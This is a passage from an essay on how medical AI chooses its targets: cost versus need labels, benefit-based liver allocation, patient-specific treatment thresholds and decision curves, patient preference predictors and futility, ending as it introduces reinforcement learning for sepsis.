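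That figure is a good measure of how badly the score compared Black patients with White ones, but it isn't an estimate of the share a fair model would select. The simulation used the illnesses each patient turned out to have, which a model can only predict. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off never got a place.

Retraining gives a more realistic estimate of how much the choice of label matters. The team built three new models in the same way, each with a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. Changing the label made little difference to accuracy. The largest drop was in predicting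 cost. The 3 per cent of patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, compared with 12.1 per cent for those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so one might hope they would correct a bad score. The hospital enrolled about 1.3 per cent of patients, and the researchers compared that group with the groups that other rules would have chosen.

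| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Doctors' and administrators' actual choices | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The doctors' choices barely differed from a random draw among patients with similar scores. Even though the doctors had each patient's records, changing the label the algorithm predicted would have had a far larger effect than their choices did.

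The manufacturer had understandable reasons to choose cost. Part of the programme's purpose was to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Cost data are also easy to find, because every insurance claim contains them. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, about how they choose a target. In textbook measurement, researchers begin with a concept such as "healthcare need" and then design a way to measure it. The interviewees mostly started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed close enough. They wanted a target that was valid, simple, predictable and portable to other settings, and that needed few resources to produce. When a target proved too hard to predict, some swapped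 it for another. This is a sensible way to finish a project, but it favours targets that are already recorded in billing data.

Sometimes a better label exists. The knee study by Pierson and colleagues changed the label, as the audit's retraining did, by training a model on patients' own pain scores instead of radiologists' grades. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite both studies as evidence that training on the true outcome, where feasible, can improve performance and reduce racial inequities.

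It is less clear that pain is the true outcome. A surgeon can ask a patient how much his knee hurts, and a model of pain doesn't predict whether an operation would relieve it. The study is still useful because its results could change who gets considered for surgery.

### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding more predictors can fail to compensate for a biased label when the label is only a proxy. Developers who can't replace a biased label often try this, usually because they assume that useful information improves the model and that training will ignore the rest.

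Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime, but the same reasoning applies to a hypothetical medical case. Two women each have three chronic illnesses on record. One lives beside a clinic and the other an hour away. Doctors record an illness only when they see the patient, so the woman who lives farther away has probably had fewer chances to be diagnosed, and her three recorded illnesses suggest that she is the sicker of the two. She will also cost less next year, because she will still live an hour away. If a developer adds distance to a cost model, the model will correctly lower her predicted cost, which moves her further down a list meant to rank patients by need.

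The general rule is to leave a predictor out if, once the other predictors are taken into account, it points one way for the proxy and the other way for the true outcome. In symbols, let Y be the true outcome, X the predictors already in the model and Z the extra one. Let P₁ be the proxy prediction from X alone and P₂ the prediction from X and Z together. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

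E[(P₂ − Y)²] − E[(P₁ − Y)²] ≥ −2 E[Cov(P₂, Y | X)]

The left side is the extra error from using Z. Suppose that among patients with the same X, those with higher predictions from the larger model tend to have less of the true outcome. The covariance is then negative, so the right side is positive and the larger model must be worse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to use more information generally holds.

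They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the audit's data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. Both their models predicted cost. One used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients.

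This remedy is practical for a hospital that can't obtain a better label, but applying it takes judgement. A developer can calculate how distance relates to cost but usually doesn't know how it relates to need, since a developer who had good data on need would have trained on it. The paper suggests collecting the true outcome for a small sample of patients, which may be enough to choose the predictors even if it is too small to train a model.

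### Testing a label before using it

The audit came after the software was already in wide use. Two newer methods aim to catch a bad target earlier.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called AEquity. The tool trains a network to compress and reconstruct the records of a small sample of patients with a given label, such as "high cost". It repeats this with samples of different sizes to estimate how much data the network needs to learn the patterns in these patients' records. If that amount is quite different for Black and White patients with the same label, the label probably picks out different kinds of people in the two groups.

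The team tried this on the audit's problem with 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the two groups differed by 0.47 on the tool's scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). For chronic conditions, there was no clear difference (−0.04 to 0.16). The tool would therefore have steered a developer towards the label that the 2019 audit favoured.

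Getting that answer from so few patients is useful, though in this case everyone already knew what it should be. The method also compares groups only with each other, so a label that misrepresents everyone's welfare to the same degree would pass. For example, readmission within thirty days might well look similar for Black and White patients, but it would still not measure whether Ruth can sleep.

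*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a broader test of whether a model predicts what its makers intended better than something it should not be predicting. Psychologists ask the same question about their questionnaires when they check that a depression scale isn't really measuring anxiety. The evaluator names one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome, recalibrates the model's scores separately for each, and tests whether the prediction errors are reliably larger for the unacceptable one. For a care-management score, the acceptable outcomes might be several signs of serious illness and the unacceptable one high spending.

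Coston has not tried the test on medical data. In one trial, she applied it to models that predict law students' grades from their test scores and earlier marks. The models passed when gender was the unacceptable outcome and failed when race was. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of applicants, and even a model trained to hide race did not pass. A failed test is officially inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

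Another reason for caution about that result is that 93 per cent of the applicants in these data are White, so anyone who guesses "White" every time will rarely be wrong, whatever the model has learned. Recalibration corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, but it doesn't make a lopsided outcome harder to guess. The model probably did pick up race, since a separate measure that doesn't depend on the proportions was also high (0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But this kind of imbalance could mislead a hospital. If "high spending" meant the top 2 per cent of patients and "serious illness" covered 40 per cent, spending would have the smaller error almost automatically. The evaluator would need to choose outcomes that are about equally common, or correct for the difference.

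### The sickest patients and the patients who would benefit

Even a hospital with a model that predicts need perfectly may not know whom to help. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes are meant for the patients who will benefit most, and that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

Ruth's risk of readmission was 40 per cent, and the nurse's phone calls did very little for her because nobody asked about the tablets. Suppose they cut her risk to 38 per cent. Maurice, another invented patient, has a risk of only 25 per cent, but he is confusing two similar-looking boxes of pills, and one phone call would cut his risk to 10 per cent. A list ranked by risk puts Ruth first, even though calling 100 people like her would prevent two readmissions and calling 100 people like Maurice would prevent fifteen.

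Statisticians write the benefit as a difference between two outcomes for the same person. Y(1) is what happens to a patient who gets the programme and Y(0) is what happens without it. The expected benefit for patients with characteristics x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A risk model estimates only Y(0). The benefit is much harder to estimate because we can observe Ruth's outcome with the calls or without them, but never both. Comparing her with patients who went without calls can mislead, because nurses tend to phone the patients they are worried about. Patients who got calls may therefore return to hospital more often than those who did not, which would make the calls look harmful in a naive model. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning calls at random, but most hospitals have never run one for their own programme.

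In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used data from five randomised trials. For each trial, they compared treating the people at highest risk of a bad outcome with treating the people with the largest predicted benefit. Two of the trials were medical, testing a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery and acupuncture for chronic headaches. The others covered grants to very poor families in India, job training and smaller school classes.

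In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, so choosing people by risk is probably better than choosing at random. But the estimates were very uncertain, and the job-training trial showed no trend. Predicting benefit directly did not work much better than predicting risk. It was clearly better only in the school trial. In the headache trial its small advantage could have been due to chance, and in the sore throat trial it did no better. The trials had too few participants, or recorded too little about them, for a model to learn who would respond.

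Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by letting it use each person's actual result. Choosing by benefit now won clearly in all five trials, and it usually kept its lead even after they distorted the data to imitate the bias in ordinary records. No hospital can know results in advance, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, it suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of good data rather than a flaw in the idea.

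A hospital might also prefer to help the sickest on grounds of justice, even if that does less good in total. In the simulations where choosing by benefit worked at all, a policymaker would typically have to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk about 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th before choosing by risk became the better policy. Some people would accept that ratio when choosing between a dying patient and one with a mild complaint, but it seems high for two patients with headaches. Sharma and Wilder also acknowledge that the comparison assumes only results matter, so someone who thinks the worst off have a claim to help regardless of the outcome would reject it.

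Developers who estimate benefit still have to choose a label, because a benefit is always an effect on some recorded outcome. If the outcome is readmission within thirty days, the model will favour patients whom the programme can keep at home for that long, even if they are readmitted soon after. In the two medical trials the outcomes were throat pain and headaches, which matter to patients directly. Developers therefore need both a suitable outcome and a good estimate of the programme's effect on it.

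The usual tests of a medical model measure how well it separates patients who will have the outcome from those who will not, rather than how much patients benefit from its use. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) proposes judging a model by the good it does when beds, scans and staff are limited. One suggested measure divides the benefit a hospital achieves by the most it could have achieved with perfect information. In a simulated emergency department with 500 patients, 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds, giving resources to the patients who would gain most from them achieved 18 to 25 per cent more benefit than using a risk cut-off, even though both policies used equally accurate predictions. The advantage grew as resources became scarcer.

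The percentages mean little, because the patients were invented and the winning policy was designed to maximise the quantity Ferzana scored it on. The simulation does show that two hospitals could buy the same model and get quite different results. But it assumes that the hospital already knows how much each patient would gain, which was the hard part in the real trials.

### Choosing who gets a liver

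Since 2018, the United Kingdom has used a score based on expected benefit to allocate many livers from deceased donors. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, uses this Transplant Benefit Score to offer the livers to adults on its national waiting list. Earlier arrangements gave more weight to how ill a patient was and let each transplant centre choose among its own patients.

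For each available liver, the software makes two predictions about every suitable patient, using details of both the patient and the donor. One is how long the patient would live without a transplant, and the other is how long the patient would live with this liver. Both predictions stop at five years. If T₀ is survival in years without the transplant and T₁ is survival with it, then

score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

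The software expresses the result in days, and the patient with the highest score usually gets the first offer. A patient who would die within weeks but do well with a new liver scores close to the maximum of about 1,826 days. A patient who would probably live for four years anyway scores low, and so does one who would probably die soon after the operation.

This target is far closer to patient welfare than next year's cost is. It measures benefit rather than need, and everyone agrees that survival matters. But it leaves out quality of life, so a year of exhaustion and repeated hospital stays on the waiting list counts the same as a year in good health. The five-year limit has attracted more criticism than this omission.

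*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) modelled the score for about 1,800 patients assessed at the transplant unit in Edinburgh. The younger and older patients were about equally ill by standard measures, but their scores were very different.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
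| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions for survival with a transplant are nearly the same because most people in both groups live close to the limit. Almost all of the difference in scores therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Younger patients are predicted to live longer without one, so they rank lower. Many of them would have to become extremely ill before they were likely to get an offer.

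Removing the five-year limit could reverse which patient ranks higher. Suppose the typical younger patient would live another 25 years with a new liver and the typical older patient another 12 (both figures are invented). Subtracting their survival without a transplant gives a gain of about 22.6 years for the younger patient and 11.3 for the older one. The younger patient gains twice as much, even though the older patient's score is nearly twice as high under the limit.

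Attia and colleagues also question the predictions themselves, because waiting-list records are biased. One likely reason is that the sickest patients have often received transplants quickly, so the records don't show how soon they would have died without one. A model trained on those records could overestimate how long similar patients can safely wait, and someone may not get a liver as a result. The example of the nurse's phone calls has the same problem.

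The transplant service defends the score by pointing to its results. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after the scheme began, and that death rates became more equal across age groups. A reasonable argument for the score is that a patient who dies this month can't be offered a liver next month, while one who can wait may still get one later. Predictions for twenty years ahead would also be based on patients who had their operations decades ago, when surgery and drugs were different.

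I don't think these replies justify five years in particular, since the younger patient's later decades are real even if nobody can predict them precisely.

A longer horizon would count at least some of them, but it would also move livers away from people in their sixties, who could fairly object that they were being left to die because of their age. Better data would make the predictions more reliable at any horizon, but it would not settle how many of a 35-year-old's future years should count against the next few years of a 65-year-old. NHS Blood and Transplant was still allocating livers with the score at the end of 2024.

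## Turning a risk estimate into a decision that fits the patient

The liver score compares patients with one another. More often, a model gives a doctor a probability for one patient, and the doctor has to decide whether to treat. An accurate probability is not enough to make that decision, because the same risk can justify treating one patient but not another.

### How high a risk is high enough

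Frank and Irene, two hypothetical patients in their seventies, have had headaches and sore scalps for two weeks. Their doctor suspects giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden, permanent blindness. Steroids greatly reduce that danger, but patients take them for months, and they can cause weight gain, sleeplessness and irritability. Both patients' biopsies were negative, but biopsies sometimes miss the disease, and a model estimates that each patient still has a 15 per cent chance of having it.

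In the 1970s the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is the better choice, assuming no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. It starts from four possible results, each with a utility, which is a number for how good that result is for the patient.

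| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | U₁ | U₂ |
| Not treated | U₃ | U₄ |

If the probability of disease is p, the expected utility of treating is pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and the expected utility of not treating is pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Let B = U₁ − U₃, the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H = U₄ − U₂, the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The two are equal at the threshold

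p* = H ÷ (H + B)

Frank would put up with a lot to keep his sight. For him, a needless course of steroids does 1 unit of harm and treating the disease brings 9 units of benefit, so his treatment threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Irene looks after a husband with dementia. The last time she took steroids she hardly slept and shouted at him every day, and she minds the treatment three times as much as Frank does. Her threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25 per cent.

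Their risk of 15 per cent lies between the two thresholds. On average, steroids would leave Frank 0.5 units better off (0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1) and Irene 1.2 units worse off (0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 3). On these numbers, the doctor should treat Frank but not Irene, although the model gave them the same risk estimate.

A threshold of 25 per cent is, if anything, too low for Irene. B is the benefit after subtracting side effects, and she would dislike the steroids just as much if she had the disease. If that reduces her benefit from 9 to 7, her threshold rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30 per cent.

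The formula can also be used backwards, to work out how bad an unexplained threshold assumes each mistake to be. Ruth's hospital phoned patients whose risk of readmission was above 30 per cent. That threshold is right only if a needless call is about three-sevenths as bad as failing to call someone who needed it. A threshold of 50 per cent would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad. Patients are unlikely to think a needless call from a nurse is as bad as a missed one, so the higher threshold would probably reflect a shortage of nurses.

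Many AI models predict a future event, such as a heart attack, rather than a disease the patient already has, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the same formula for both. Someone who has had a blood clot may take a drug to prevent another, at the risk of serious bleeding. An analyst who treats the next clot as the disease, and then includes it again when valuing the results, has counted it twice. The better method compares the clots that the drug prevents with the bleeding it causes. Let h be the risk of a serious bleed from the drug, r the share of clots it prevents, and v how bad the patient thinks a bleed is compared with a clot. The drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above

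v × h ÷ r

Suppose the drug causes a serious bleed in 4 per cent of patients over five years and prevents 80 per cent of clots. The treatment threshold is then a 5 per cent five-year risk of a clot for someone who thinks a bleed and a clot equally bad, and 15 per cent for someone who thinks a bleed three times as bad. Many guidelines class a five-year risk of 15 per cent as intermediate and anything above 30 per cent as high, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how those levels were calculated.

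Both formulas assume that the patient wants the best result on average. People often don't choose that way, and some will accept a worse average to rule out a disaster. The formulas also need a reliable probability. If the model's developers had data on only a few hundred patients, a realistic estimate for Frank and Irene might be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent. That range includes both their thresholds, so the doctor would be wrong to treat the difference between 15 and 25 per cent as decisive.

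### Judging a model by the decisions it leads to

The same reasoning can show which of two models would lead to better decisions. Developers usually report either a model's accuracy or the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient with the disease than to one without it. Neither figure reflects how bad each kind of mistake is.

Andrew Vickers and colleagues introduced an alternative, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It uses a quantity called **net benefit**, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives as

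net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p* ÷ (1 − p*)

Here n is the number of patients. Among those the model flags, true positives have the disease and false positives don't. The last term, p* ÷ (1 − p*), equals H ÷ B. At Frank's threshold of 10 per cent it is one-ninth, so nine needless treatments cancel out one that was needed. At Irene's threshold of 25 per cent it is one-third, so it takes only three needless treatments to cancel out a needed one.

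Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and a hospital is choosing between two models. At a threshold of 10 per cent, model A flags 90 people who have the disease and 225 who don't. Its net benefit is 0.090 − 0.225 ÷ 9 = 0.065, which is as good as finding 65 people with the disease and treating nobody needlessly. Model B flags 75 people who have the disease and 180 who don't. At a threshold of 25 per cent, model A flags 45 people with the disease and 75 without it, while model B flags 55 with the disease and 45 without it.

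| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | Threshold 10% | Threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 40 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | −200 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

A perfect model would score 100. Patients like Frank do better with model A and patients like Irene with model B. Accuracy does not show this difference, because model B is more accurate at both thresholds. Treating nobody is 90 per cent accurate, more than either model at the lower threshold, but helps no one. A decision curve plots the net benefit at every reasonable threshold, and the curves for these two models would cross between 10 and 25 per cent.

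The method is appealing partly because nobody has to put numbers on four separate utilities. In an example from *Determining the Target Population That Would Most Benefit from Screening*, a study of scarring of the liver, a clinician who would accept ten biopsies to find one case of cirrhosis has a threshold of 10 per cent. In another example, from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. These trade-offs are much easier to judge than what cirrhosis is worth on a scale from 0 to 1. But in the liver example, the clinician decides how many biopsies are acceptable, even though patients undergo them. A hospital that buys model A for its net benefit at a 10 per cent threshold will still serve Irene badly if the software applies that threshold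 to her.

### Letting the threshold follow the patient

The ethicist Kathleen Creel and co-authors from radiology, philosophy and AI argued in a *Nature Medicine* commentary that no single risk threshold can suit every patient. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI summarises their view as putting the patient's values first. Their main example is breast screening, where software estimates the probability of cancer from a scan and advises calling the woman back if it exceeds a threshold set by a programmer. The software could instead show the probability and let the woman and her clinician choose the threshold, or base its recommendation on her own answers about risk.

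Creel and her co-authors favour either of these alternatives. They don't think having a radiologist check the software's advice is enough, because the radiologist may not know how the woman feels about a needless biopsy either. When they surveyed US patient-advocacy groups, most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader. Most also disliked the idea that software or a doctor might hide uncertainty from them or deal with it without considering their preferences.

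Rosalind McDougall had made a similar case about treatment in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example is Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups. A doctor could discuss the list with the patient afterwards, and IBM advertised the product partly on that basis. McDougall thinks this brings in the patient's values too late. By the time someone with terminal cancer says she would rather avoid more chemotherapy, the program has already rated it green, and she has to argue against that rating.

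McDougall's remedy is **value-flexible** design, in which the patient's own goals determine from the start how the system ranks treatments. Designers had already tried to build shared values such as privacy into technology, but she wants a system that can rank the same treatments differently for two people with the same disease. Her precedent is a city-planning simulation for a bitterly disputed development. Its designers let each group judge the options by its own values and didn't favour any group's.

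In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replies that Watson only gives advice and that the doctor and patient still make the decision. He adds that doctors have always presented patients with ranked options, and that software able to process large amounts of data is better placed than an overworked oncologist to take individual wishes into account. But he also argues that if the calculation includes the patient's wishes, the advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical, which would make it a poor basis for a shared decision.

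The distinction between advice and decisions doesn't fully answer McDougall's argument, since the order of a list can influence people who are free to ignore it. Watson's ranking also wasn't purely medical, because it left out quality of life. But Di Nucci is right that a single score mixing a patient's prognosis with her preferences is dangerous. The threshold formula offers a possible way to avoid such a score. The software can estimate p, the patient can supply H and B, and the screen can show all three. A doctor who disagrees can then see whether the disagreement is about the medicine or the patient's wishes.

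Someone also has to tell a flexible system whose values to use. Yu and colleagues contrast the short 14-year-old discussed earlier with an eight-year-old who has very little growth hormone and a mutation that explains why. Treating the younger boy is uncontroversial. The older boy's hormone level peaked at 8 in a test where American doctors count anything above 10 as normal and many other countries use a cutoff of 7, so even his diagnosis depends on where he lives. Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy over treating him comes from how differently the boy, his parents, his doctor, the drug company and the insurer value a little extra height.

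More precise measurements would not resolve that disagreement. Yu and colleagues regard the utilities of competing parties as fundamentally incompatible, and there is no neutral way to average the boy's wishes with his insurer's. An insurer can write a language model's instructions as easily as a patient can, so a system with adjustable values protects patients only if somebody controls who can change the settings.

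### Reasons the patient can check

An earlier reply to the charge of "machine paternalism" was that a doctor who knows what a system maximises can tell the patient and take it into account. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that this knowledge is not enough. Their patient, Alice, is in much the same position as Daniel. She has advanced cancer and wants to see her granddaughter born in six months. An algorithm that maximises QALYs recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy. The algorithm does better than doctors on average, but it cannot explain its recommendation.

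Bob knows that the algorithm aims to maximize QALYs and that this isn't Alice's priority, but he can't tell whether the difference matters in her case. The algorithm may have recommended palliative care because it predicted severe suffering from chemotherapy, which Alice would not accept either. Or chemotherapy might not keep her alive for six months, in which case palliative care would be better by her own standard too. Bob therefore risks imposing a goal she doesn't share if he follows the advice, and discarding accurate information about her prognosis if he ignores it.

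Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a decision must fit the patient's values and that she must be able to understand why it does. Their other example shows why the second condition matters. A doctor who has known his patient for thirty years tells her to trust him, and he is right about what she would want. She has good grounds to believe him, but he has still taken over a decision about her body. Patients may also be more likely to keep to a treatment when they understand its purpose.

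Value-flexible software doesn't meet the second condition by itself. Its questionnaire would also be unbearable if it were long enough to capture everything that might matter to a patient, such as a granddaughter's birth, and a short one would miss the birth. The answers can also go out of date quickly. A man who wanted no more treatment on Monday may change his mind on Tuesday, when his daughter finds out she is pregnant.

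Muralidharan and colleagues think that the obvious alternative, explaining the algorithm's recommendation, usually provides the wrong information. In their example, a patient called Hal learns that the system recommended palliative care largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate in the training data with palliative care scoring best. Hal rejects the advice as absurd and has chemotherapy, which makes him worse off because palliative care was right for him for other reasons. For instance, he loves food, and chemotherapy takes away his appetite and makes his mouth sore.

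They therefore propose a second program, probably a language model, to describe what someone would have to value for the recommendation to be right. Alice might read that chemotherapy would give her only six more months and make her moderately less comfortable. She could answer that six months is exactly what she needs, and Bob could then set the recommendation aside for a reason they both understand. The program needs only an outline of her values because she fills in the rest.

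This program is still hypothetical. Its serious weakness is that the reasons it gives need not be the ones that produced the recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues say that this doesn't matter, because good reasons are good however a machine arrived at its answer. That is true if Bob can check the reasons. But the reason to listen to the algorithm was that it might detect something Bob can't, and he won't learn what that was from an invented justification. A fluent program could also produce a convincing case for a bad recommendation. Hal would be right to take the badminton as a warning about the system, even if palliative care suited him.

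### Finding out what the patient values

All these proposals depend on knowing what the patient wants. The direct method is to ask, using the standard gamble, the time trade-off, or a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers use to measure a client's risk tolerance. Creel and her co-authors suggest such a questionnaire for screening. It would need careful testing, because people's answers change with the wording. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble, so they can't weigh it against a missed cancer. Others have no settled view or prefer not to answer. The software needs a default threshold for them, which someone other than the patient has to choose.

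A decision aid, such as a booklet or a program, explains the options before asking the patient which results matter most. That should give better answers than a questionnaire alone, but they help only if the clinician uses them. McDougall cites research that few clinicians consistently try to involve patients and that even fewer adjust care to their preferences. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* offers a guide to shared decisions about AI, built around values such as trust, privacy and safety. When the paper was published, the guide's effect on clinical practice had yet to be tested.

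Neither method works for someone who is unconscious. Relatives usually speak for such patients, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatives and other surrogates misidentified the patient's wishes in a third to a half of cases. Some relatives insist on treatment because of guilt, religious belief or unrealistic hopes, even when the patient would have refused it.

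A **patient preference predictor** uses the choices of similar people to estimate what a patient would have chosen. It might use age, sex and diagnosis to predict whether a man would want to stay on a ventilator. Critics object that this treats him as a sample of his demographic group, and that his own values play no part in the prediction even if it is right.

Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised version, trained on material that the patient produced or that describes him. His emails, for example, might show how he talked about his father's last months in hospital. The model could also predict how much weight he would want his family's views to have, or whether he would want anyone to consult such a model at all. The personalised model is still an idea rather than a product. Earp also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which is sympathetic to his proposal.

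Prince and colleagues defend using AI predictions by comparing them with those of relatives, who they say are "no more reliable than chance". This overstates their evidence, because relatives who are wrong a third of the time are clearly more reliable than chance when there are two options. They acknowledge that no one has yet shown whether AI would predict more or less accurately than surrogates.

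Patients' preferences also change. Prince and colleagues cite some research finding that only about 70 per cent of patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time. A model with a perfect record of what patients used to want would then be out of date for about 30 per cent of them, which is close to the error rate of the better surrogates. Prince and colleagues reply that this limits any prediction, whether a person or a model makes it. They would also give some weight to the patient's future well-being, especially when the model predicts that he would refuse life-saving treatment. That is a sensible precaution because wrongly withholding such treatment can't be undone, but it brings back some of the paternalism that the predictor was supposed to avoid.

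Another worry is that doctors will rely on predictions instead of talking to patients. Suppose a model had correctly predicted from all Irene's messages that she would refuse steroids. Her doctor might then never have asked why. If he had spent ten minutes talking to her about it, he could have arranged for someone to stay with her husband at night during the first month, and she might have minded the steroids no more than Frank does. Her threshold would then have fallen from 25 to 10 per cent, and she would have wanted the treatment at a risk of 15 per cent.

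Lindblom and Gustavsson, in *Computer programs for moral advice*, raise a related objection to software that advises on ethical questions. They discuss a method that Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer propose in the book *Moral AI*. Developers would survey people's moral views, measure how much weight people give to different considerations, correct for ignorance and bias, combine the results into a group judgement, and train a model on it. Lindblom and Gustavsson think developers should collect people's reasons instead of their preferences, and build in deliberation instead of rankings. They also warn users not to mistake a prediction of what people would say for a judgement about what is right.

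The objection is strongest when the patient can still talk, but the personalised predictor is meant only for patients who no longer can. Their relatives and doctors are already guessing what they would want. Even for these patients, Prince and colleagues accept that accuracy may not be enough. If patients would rather have their families decide, knowing that families make more mistakes, then respecting their autonomy may mean not using the predictor.

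### When treatment may be futile

Disputes about these guesses are most serious in intensive care, where doctors sometimes want to withdraw treatment they consider futile and the family wants it to continue. Prince and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "futile". The treatment may have almost no chance of working, or the life it would preserve may be of very poor quality.

On the first meaning, hospitals might look for a cut-off such as a 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent chance of recovery. A better prognosis from AI could correct a family's false hopes or a doctor's overconfidence, and end disputes that rest on those mistakes. But it can't determine where the cut-off should be. When the alternative is certain death, a patient may reasonably want a very small chance. If she thinks recovery is 999 times as good as another week in intensive care is bad, her threshold under the formula is 0.1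 per cent. If her chance were between 0.1 and 1 per cent, a hospital with a 1 per cent rule would overrule her even if everyone agreed on the prognosis.

The prognosis may also be wrong in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of 100 patients with a particular brain injury, and all 80 die. Of the other 20, four recover. A model trained on these records could learn that 4 per cent of such patients recover, although the rate among those who stayed on treatment was 20 per cent. The 80 may have had a lower chance than that even with treatment, since doctors probably continued treating the patients who looked most promising. If the model's low estimate then leads to more withdrawals, the next set of records will seem to confirm it. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whose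 treatment continued despite a poor prognosis, though hospitals may have few such patients.

Deciding whether a patient's quality of life would be too poor to justify keeping them alive requires the patient's own view, or a guess at it. Prince and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also survey local people and use a model to compare a family's request with the range of answers. This comparison could reassure a doctor that a request is less strange than it seemed. But it is a poor test of whether a request is reasonable, because a family from a religious minority could fall outside the range just because the minority is small.

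Prince and colleagues cite evidence that doctors may tell patients nothing more can help when the real reason for stopping treatment is its cost. Software that reported the chance of recovery and the cost separately would make this reason harder to hide. Prince and colleagues also consider combining the two by ranking patients on each and multiplying the ranks, but this would discard most of the information. For example, the patient ranked second on cost would have the same rank whether their treatment cost $1,000 more than the first patient's or $100,000 more.

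Prince and colleagues want doctors or courts to keep the final decision, and they would allow AI only if it is at least as accurate as current practice. How much a prediction would count depends on the law. In Texas, they report, a doctor may withdraw treatment he considers futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, the patient's substitute decision-maker or an independent board makes the final decision, so a family that has read the same prognosis can refuse to let doctors withdraw treatment.

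## Reward functions for treatment over time

Withdrawing treatment is a single decision, but most intensive care is a long series of smaller ones. Nadia, an invented patient, is 58 and makes wedding dresses. A kidney infection has led to sepsis, and her blood pressure is falling. Every few hours her doctors decide how much intravenous fluid to give her and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too much fluid can build up in her lungs, and high doses of a vasopressor can cut off the blood supply to her fingers. Each choice also changes her condition, which affects which choices make sense later.

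The threshold formula applies to a single decision about whether to treat, so it doesn't suit treatment over time. Researchers have turned to reinforcement learning instead, and their most common example is sepsis.

### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of a system that chooses treatments over time. The **state** describes the patient at one moment, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. An **action** is a treatment the doctors could give next. A **policy** is a rule that picks an action for every state. The **reward function** scores what happens after the action.

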